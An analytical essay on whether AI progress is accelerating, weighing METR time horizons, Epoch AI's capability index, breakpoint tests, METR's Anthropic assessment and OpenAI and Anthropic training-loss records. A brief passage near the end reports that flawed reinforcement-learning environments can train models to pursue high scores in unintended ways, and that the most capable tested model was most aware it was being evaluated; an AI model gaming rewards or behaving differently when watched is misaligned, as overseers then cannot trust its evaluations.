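METR estimated the best models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours, a working week. In its original data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the actual 80% horizon was about 8 hours.

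The original model's accelerating curve was too high by a factor of about 250. It predicted that AI would be completing year-long tasks by now and would become a superhuman coder in January 2027. Most of the error came from combining shrinking doubling times with the faulty formula for AI's help. Correcting the formula reduces the error to a factor of four, and removing AI's help nearly eliminates it. The simulations also included doubling times slower than the median, so some of their accelerating paths would have been closer. The outcome rules out the combination of shrinking doubling times and the faulty formula, but it doesn't rule out each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

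Hilton expected a return towards the five-year trend, but that has not happened so far either. Kokotajlo also thought in December 2025 that the burst of progress from reinforcement learning should soon fade, but METR's latest doubling time is still about half the old seven months. A faster exponential with a constant doubling time explains this as well as an accelerating curve does.

Mathematics may be a better place to look for acceleration. In a later post, Hilton quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who observed that the time people need for the problems AI can solve had been growing tenfold a year, from about five seconds for school problems to about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. METR's chart is currently rising at the same pace. At that rate, AI would solve a problem needing 10,000 human hours in 2029, or in late 2027 if each doubling took 10% less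 time than the last. Yet AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 2026.

Hilton writes that a careful study confirming this break would be substantial evidence against the earlier argument for exponential growth. One reason to wait for that study is that a time horizon takes failures into account, while announcements leave out many of them. Another is that some famous problems may suit AI unusually well. Hilton also notes that Epoch AI's capability index for mathematics has not accelerated over the same period.

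METR's chart may not settle the question for software in time to be useful. Starting from 16 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time, the two curves take about 15 months to differ by a factor of two, when one gives a horizon of 300 hours and the other 610. To distinguish them, METR would need many tasks that take a skilled person two to four months, and would have to pay people to do them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that the cost would make METR almost stop measuring horizons by 2027, which would leave forecasters unable to tell steady growth from the approach to a pole.

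## Did AI progress speed up in 2024 and again in 2025?

Forecasters can check whether progress has already changed pace, though they can't yet measure the very long time horizons on which the *AI 2027* curve depends. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025. A feedback loop may have begun if AI caused the later speed-up by helping with research, but the evidence for a loop is much weaker if the cause was a single new training method that reached different companies at different times.

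### How Epoch AI builds the ECI scale

For the paper behind ECI, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at zero, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates, so the upward trend over time comes from the scores.

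The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's units or zero point. Doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every C and D. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one commonsense test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while the public index fixes the index scores of two models. Neither convention affects claims about acceleration, because stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change the ratio of two trend slopes.

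The assumed S-shape matters more because it determines how far apart the models are on the capability scale. Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year for four years on one scale. On another scale, where each of those 10-point steps counts 1.5 times as much as the one before, the same models' yearly gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and 33.75 points, so progress looks 2.25 times as fast in the last two years as in the first two.

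The choice of scale matters less for an abrupt break. If f(C) is the new scale, its slope over time is f′(C) times the old slope. Since f′(C) is the same just before and just after the break, the ratio of the two slopes doesn't change. But an analyst with a dozen noisy scores usually can't tell an abrupt break from a gentle curve, and has to compare average slopes over a year or more on each side, which do depend on the scale.

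The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. Claude models do better on a coding test, and worse on a test that uses images, than their overall capability predicts. New data can reorder models too. Gemini 3 Pro is 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in one version of Epoch AI's table and slightly behind it in a later version.

### The 2024 speed-up

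Ho and colleagues fitted a two-segment line to the best models' scores, with the breakpoint estimated from the data. The fitted break falls in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after, which is 1.95 times as fast. On the public scale those slopes are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dates it to October 2024.

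Epoch AI later divided the models by type instead of by date. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The ECI breakpoint comes five months before the reasoning models that supposedly caused it. One explanation is that the two segments of the fit must meet, so the fit cannot show a jump. In Epoch AI's later data, a straight line through the leading reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the line through the others and is steeper by about 7.8 points a year. The two lines, extended backwards, meet 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years before that start, in about February 2024. The fit could therefore show a jump in September 2024 as a change of slope that spring.

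Another explanation is that progress sped up before reasoning models appeared. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year. The slope of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, whose score has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Without GPT-4, the slope is almost 11 points a year, and the advantage of reasoning models shrinks from more than twofold to about 1.3-fold.

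Epoch AI's backtest of eight curves is better evidence of a change. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

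The three positive results are only partly independent. ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style scores account for 85% of the variation in log time horizons. All three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, the areas best suited to reinforcement learning.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike in the settings where developers have recently trained them. One would expect this result if the speed-up came from training on particular kinds of task. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily fail to show up.

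### Testing for a breakpoint

To test for a break, an analyst asks whether a two-segment line improves on a straight one by more than chance would explain. Suppose the date of the possible break is known in advance. Let S1 be the sum of squared errors for the straight line, S2 the sum for the two-segment line and n the number of models. The usual test statistic is:

F = (S1 − S2) / (S2/(n − 3))

The numerator is the improvement in fit from allowing a second slope. The denominator estimates the random variation. It divides S2 by n − 3 because the two-segment line has three adjustable numbers once its breakpoint is fixed. If 15 models give S1 = 30 and S2 = 20, then F = 10/(20/12) = 6. With 15 models and a fixed break date, chance alone produces an F above 4.75 only 5% of the time, so the break looks statistically significant.

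If the analyst tried every date and kept the best, a threshold of 4.75 is too low. Even when the underlying trend is straight, noise will make a bend fit better at some dates than others, and the search picks the date where it fits best. In a long record, the 5% threshold is 3.84 for a date fixed in advance. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated that it rises to about 8.7 when the analyst searches the middle 70% of the record for a change in one coefficient.

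Andrews's figure applies when the explanatory variable has no trend, but here that variable is time. Moving the bend in a line by a month hardly changes the fit, so the search has fewer distinct chances to find a bend. A standard approximation puts the threshold for this case at about 6.4 in a long record. The F of 6 in the example is below that, and the right threshold for only 15 models would be even higher. Keeping the threshold at 3.84 would give false alarms up to about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

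For a short list of AI models, simulation is safer than either threshold. The analyst generates thousands of datasets that follow a straight-line trend, with the same release dates and a realistic amount of noise, then finds the best break in each and notes the F that only 5% of them exceed. The simulated noise should include any tendency for errors to persist from one model to the next, because several models in a row from one good training run can look like a new trend.

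Ho and colleagues did something similar with a simpler alarm, which goes off when the slope after the best breakpoint is at least twice the slope before. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a real doubling within two or three months. It also went off in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. At the average false alarm rate, someone who gave an acceleration a 50% chance beforehand should be only about 72% confident after an alarm, even if the alarm never misses a real acceleration. In the actual data, the slope after the April 2024 break was 1.95 times the slope before, just too small an increase to set off the alarm.

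Dividing models by type avoids searching for a date, but it has a subtler version of the same problem, since analysts began comparing reasoning models with others partly because progress already seemed to have sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The 2024 break is convincing mainly because the faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI's reasoning trend now covers almost two years, much longer than a lucky run of releases would probably last.

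### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw better evidence about the later speed-up than anyone else outside Anthropic had. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

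The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is wider than the interval because it includes some of the uncertainty about how to model the data. If analysts chose October 2025 because scores rose faster after it, the interval also doesn't account for that choice.

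The estimate fell to 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that earlier scores for Anthropic's models might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Such estimates change easily, as a rough calculation from Epoch AI's public scores shows. The best score rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. It then rose by about 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Starting with o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini lowers the earlier rate to 9 points a year and raises the ratio to 1.9.

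METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's increase from 1 to 1.9 times its old pace, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

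Readers can check the speed-up itself much more easily than its attribution to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

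The redactions don't show that METR's conclusion is wrong, and Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. But METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, and one of the Anthropic researchers quoted in the report favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

The size and cause of the speed-up matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which, according to Cotra, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed an early warning threshold, though it agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from them were low.

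### One speed-up per company

After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that the best models are not improving four times as fast as they did in 2023. They would be if the rate of progress had doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. On this reading, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI led the field after its speed-up, so the industry-wide trend was then largely OpenAI's.

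Epoch AI's public scores broadly support that account. The rates below simply connect the first and last model in each row.

| Company | First and last model | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2024 to April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11 |
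| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

Anthropic's pace hardly changed in 2024 and rose by about 70% in late 2025. The 70% figure is sensitive to which model ends the last row. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, and ending the row with it instead reduces the rate from 22 to 18. OpenAI's change is much larger than twofold here because GPT-4o was only slightly better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI's best score then rose by almost 14 points in the roughly four months between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and o1, about as much as it later gained in a year.

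nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up for the same reason, which was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, since the agents of the time were not good enough. If reinforcement learning could double OpenAI's pace without them, it could presumably double Anthropic's too.

This account also offers another explanation for METR's estimate of 1.4 times across all developers. If most developers had already sped up by October 2025, including their models would make the estimated change smaller than it was for Anthropic alone.

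The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's argument, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the company's trend steepened. That model scored 7.5 points higher than the one released four months earlier, but the pace then slowed until the autumn. nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right if Anthropic used reinforcement learning on a small scale at first and expanded it late in 2025. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how much computing power Anthropic used for reinforcement learning each month.

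METR's and nostalgebraist's conclusions are also more compatible than they first appear. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably helped to start the speed-up, and its 80% refers to the acceleration today. Reinforcement learning could have helped start the speed-up, with AI research assistance contributing later. But AECI covers only about a year since the break, which is very little time to separate two overlapping causes.

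### A jump at Mythos

A single unusually good model can also make a whole trend look steeper, especially near the end of the record. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, may be an example. Anthropic calculated that it was 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months ahead, while Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above that trend.

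Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists some explanations for Mythos's result that don't involve a lasting acceleration. The result might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on ECI, or the company might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. A one-off increase in compute brings later progress forward without speeding up the underlying trend.

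Anthropic's unreleased models are the main evidence that progress did not just jump once and then return to its old pace. Mowshowitz says that the public scores could fit that pattern, but that the internal models reported by METR score too high for it. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. METR's finding about training compute also counts against Todd's last explanation.

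A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. dprkay also tried changing the slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, and got a slope 1.69 times the old one. Both figures are within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the replots support a lasting acceleration. dprkay differs from METR mainly in attributing part of the gain to a single event.

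Two of the internal scores may also not be independent of the public ones. Each shares a date with a public model and differs from that model's score by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, so dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, a lucky pretraining run would raise both scores in a pair, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

dprkay wondered whether METR's statement about compute ruled out a jump or only a lasting increase in the growth of compute. Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 that dprkay found it hard not to assume a jump. If compute for Mythos was on trend, compute for Opus 4.7 was presumably well below it. A figure for each model's training compute would answer the question, and would also show whether it makes sense to put Opus and Mythos models on one line.

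### Telling a one-off gain from a feedback loop

Future progress depends on whether the change was a jump, a lasting change of slope or a feedback loop. After a jump, the old slope returns. If a single change of method raised the slope, progress continues at the new slope, or slows once developers have finished scaling up the method. In a strengthening feedback loop, each generation of models speeds up development of the next by more than the previous generation did, so the slope keeps rising.

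We will be able to tell some of these cases apart quickly as more scores come in. METR's recent AECI trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If there was only a one-time jump, with growth then continuing at the old rate, the forecast would diverge from the recent trend by 14 points a year. That is far more than Epoch AI's error of roughly 3 points either way for recent leading models. But slopes of 1.63 and 1.9 times the old one differ by only 4 points a year, so a year of new data might not be enough to tell them apart.

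The latest score gives little sign of a further acceleration. In December, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reported an AECI score of 186.3 for an internal model, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. (Seth Lifland is not Eli Lifland, the *AI 2027* forecaster.) The 6.9-point gap is just under three months of progress at METR's rate, and a commenter calculated that the new model was on trend. A continued fast pace is evidence against a one-off jump, but either reinforcement learning or a feedback loop could produce it.

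To distinguish those two, researchers need measurements of what goes into AI progress as well as scores. Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping if it has doubled overall progress. Training compute also contributes to progress, so improvements in algorithms would have to come about two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally:

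rate of algorithmic improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows as before, algorithms need four to nine times as much labour to improve two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the factor today is about 10. The answer depends heavily on the assumed exponent of 0.5 for labour. With an exponent of 0.3, even a 2.5-fold speed-up would require about 21 times as much labour.

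Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. This is close to Cotra's guess but is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Data from OpenAI are less encouraging for the feedback account. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI tokens had grown by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. We might expect researchers with ten times as much effective labour to run more experiments, but they may lack the computing power and may be choosing better experiments instead. OpenAI's experience also may not match Anthropic's.

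A more direct test would hold computing power fixed. Developers could train small models with each month's methods and measure how fast the compute needed for a given score falls. Public estimates of that rate are far too rough to show whether progress sped up. Ho and colleagues put the reduction at about sixfold a year, with a range from no reduction to 50-fold. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would square the annual factor to 36, which is still inside that range.

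Even if algorithmic progress clearly sped up, that would not show that AI had caused it. To test this, a company could give randomly chosen research teams its newest internal model a few months early and compare the improvements each team finds. It could also publish when staff began using each model, alongside its monthly spending on reinforcement learning. If AI assistance is responsible, progress should speed up some months after researchers get better models, even when spending on reinforcement learning is growing no faster than before.

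Evidence that AI caused a twofold speed-up would still leave the strength of the feedback loop uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, that labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first stage, but only slight evidence that extra labour can keep raising the total effort without more computing power for experiments. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should conclude that research effort produced better models more easily than expected, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well.

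## The 2026 break in OpenAI's training-loss record

Scores such as ECI measure finished models, so they can't show how much of a speed-up came from reinforcement learning and how much from better base models. Pretraining loss measures the base model alone, but AI companies rarely publish it. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of 13 of the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training.

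OpenAI's training loss barely changed for almost three years and then fell steeply in 2026. METR calculated that it was falling about seven times as fast as before, whereas the ECI speed-up of 2024 was about twofold.

### What OpenAI published

The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives AECI scores for five of the models.

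| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It was about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a small difference compounds because it applies to every token. If both models split the code into the same tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra gives a typical 100-token stretch about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

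Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki also forecast that AI could "conceivably" bring an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. He said further transformative abilities should appear once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

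The first forecast has no probability and rests more on an analogy than on the curve. AI can check a proof with little compute, but testing whether a new training method works at full scale takes an expensive training run. The second forecast depends on a threshold that researchers can find only by training a model past it, which is the same problem Du and colleagues had with benchmark scores. overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reprints.

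### METR's two-segment fit

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's training-loss figures. On the fitted lines, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit implies a drop of about 0.12 in the nine months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, more than in the previous three years.

At least seven of the 13 models came out before the break (GPT-5.2 and the first six in the table), so the second slope depends on at most six points. That is very few, but the change is too large to be the kind of false alarm that breakpoint searches often produce. From GPT-4 to o3, every loss in the table is between 0.876 and 0.91, and GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.115 below the bottom of that range.

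Cotra and colleagues show the unreleased model on their chart but leave it out of the fit. This is sensible because the horizontal axis is release date, and the model doesn't have one. A company can measure a model's loss months before releasing it, so plotting this one at its measurement date would make the recent slope look too steep.

The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the break itself. METR got ratios from four to ten when it fitted the trend in other ways, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier slope is so close to zero that small changes to it move the ratio a lot. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 the loss fell by 0.017 a year, and the recent fall of 0.156 a year is nine times that. Between GPT-4 and o3 it fell by only 0.004 a year, which would make the ratio about forty. A forecaster should therefore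 give more weight to the recent slope than to the ratio.

There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4's loss would then be 0.958 in the new units instead of 0.91, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.054 rather than 0.006. The 2024 tokenizer change could therefore make the earlier years look flatter than they were, but it can't have caused a break in 2026.

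The researcher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The small sample is less of a problem here because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard sample raises all the losses together.

Changes in training data are harder to rule out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not compare models by their loss on a fixed dataset because the models had been trained on different data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. They used benchmark scores instead, and found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They tested small models, but if data matters as much at OpenAI,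 some of the 2026 drop in loss could come from training data that is more like the test data.

### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to training compute. A common one is:

L = E + A/C^α

L is the loss, C is compute, and A and α are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict code perfectly. If compute grows exponentially at a rate g, then differentiating gives:

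rate at which L falls = αg(L − E)

The loss falls at a rate proportional to its distance from E, so it should fall more and more slowly if compute grows steadily. If E were 0.5, for example, that distance would have shrunk from about 0.38 at the break to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the rate should have dropped by about 30%.

For the fall to speed up sevenfold instead, g must have risen about sevenfold. The formula also works with effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, but even then a sevenfold rise is hard to believe if OpenAI's pretraining had been advancing normally. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that algorithms alone become six times as efficient each year. If effective compute had been growing sixfold a year before the break, it would have had to grow 6⁷-fold, or about 280,000-fold, a year afterward. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it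 would have had to grow about 17-fold, which is fast but believable. The break is therefore much easier to explain if OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled beforehand.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

### A backlog of research and computing power

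gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that there was such a stall and that public information largely explains the break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used a stock of computing power that it had not been able to exploit.

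gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another big run. gw calls such a run the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

GPT-4.5's loss also supports gw's account. OpenAI had this base model, with a loss of 0.876, by early 2025, but o3 and GPT-5.2 had higher losses. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So the first part of the 2026 improvement only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a larger model.

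But a backlog can only bring the loss down to where it would have been without the stall, and nobody knows where that is. If the loss had kept falling at its pace from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it would be about 0.85 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is far below that. gw could reply that GPT-4.5 came out during the stalled years, so the pace between those two models doesn't show how fast the loss normally falls. This is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the backlog unknown.

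The accounts differ more clearly about what should happen next. If a backlog caused the drop, the loss should soon fall more slowly. If AI is speeding up pretraining research, the recent pace should continue or increase. The table shows how the best loss would change from the unreleased model's 0.732 at three rates of decline.

| From November 2026 | Fall per year | Loss in November 2027 | Reaches 0.70 |
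|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog used up, old slope returns | 0.022 | 0.71 | spring 2028 |
| Backlog used up, average pace since GPT-4 | 0.049 | 0.68 | summer 2027 |
| Recent slope continues | 0.156 | 0.58 | early 2027 |

OpenAI could distinguish the last row from the other two within about six months by publishing the losses of new models as it trains them. Release dates would be a poorer guide, because a company can hold a model back for reasons unrelated to its loss.

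If training loss keeps falling fast, that would count against the backlog explanation, but it would not prove that AI was responsible, since new data centres or a better training mix could have the same effect. Coding agents may also have helped OpenAI clear its backlog in 2026, in which case both causes contributed. If the 2026 break came mostly from delayed human work, it is weak evidence for the further break that Pachocki's avalanche would require.

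### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss values. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so its values are on a different scale, from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its best unreleased model. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan holds that only the slopes are comparable between companies. Even comparing slopes requires caution, because the same model improvement lowers loss more on some text than on other text.

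Each rate below is calculated from only the first and last model in its row, using the losses that 机器之心 lists. The article dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced it in November, so the third rate uses November. The September date would raise that rate from 0.022 to 0.031.

| First and last model | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 0.027 |
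| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview | June 2024 to April 2026 | 0.016 |
| Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2 | April to November 2026 | 0.022 |
| Mythos Preview to best unreleased model | April to November 2026 | 0.043 |

Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is unclear because the 2026 pace among released models in the table, 0.022 a year, is about the same as the average of 0.021 since Claude 1. The pace doubles only if the last point is an unreleased model, and that comparison mixes a release date with an internal date. If Mythos Preview was ready three months before its release, the rate in the last row falls from 0.043 to 0.030.

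METR suggests that part of the difference between the companies may come from OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling. This fits gw's account well, because a company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. From March 2023 to November 2026, Anthropic's best loss fell by 28% and OpenAI's by 20%, though the comparison is rough because the test data differ. OpenAI's pretraining has improved much less evenly than Anthropic's, but these figures give no sign that it has improved more over the whole period.

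Larger training runs may not explain much of Anthropic's progress. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each to train, often much less. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have driven so much of the gain that a model's loss is now a better guide to its ability than its total training compute.

### Loss as a proxy for capability

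Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Loss is useful for this because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, saturates more slowly than most benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

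The first matters most for forecasting. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can be very large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability scale. That 22-point gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

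Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose over eight months from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A forecaster with only the loss record would have seen no progress during that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add other training objectives, or use an unfamiliar format for the test text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would lose almost no revenue by doing this, whereas lowering a model's score on a capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. The objection applies to future losses under a limit, not to the figures already published, but adopting Pachocki's proposal could therefore make the record less useful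 for forecasting.

The third problem is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in any of them can train a model to pursue a high score in unintended ways. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

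### Why the capability indexes show no break

If lower loss makes models more capable, capability scores should rise faster when loss falls seven times faster. METR found no such speed-up in early 2026 in either ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Conversely, OpenAI's capability scores sped up in 2024, as nostalgebraist noted, while its loss was nearly flat.

Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, even with no further progress in reinforcement learning. The actual gain was 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, compared with about 24 a year from GPT-4o to o3, when the loss barely changed. This calculation is rough, because the conversion rate comes from only two models and GPT-4.5 may have had other advantages over GPT-4o, but the relation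 between loss and capability is clearly not constant.

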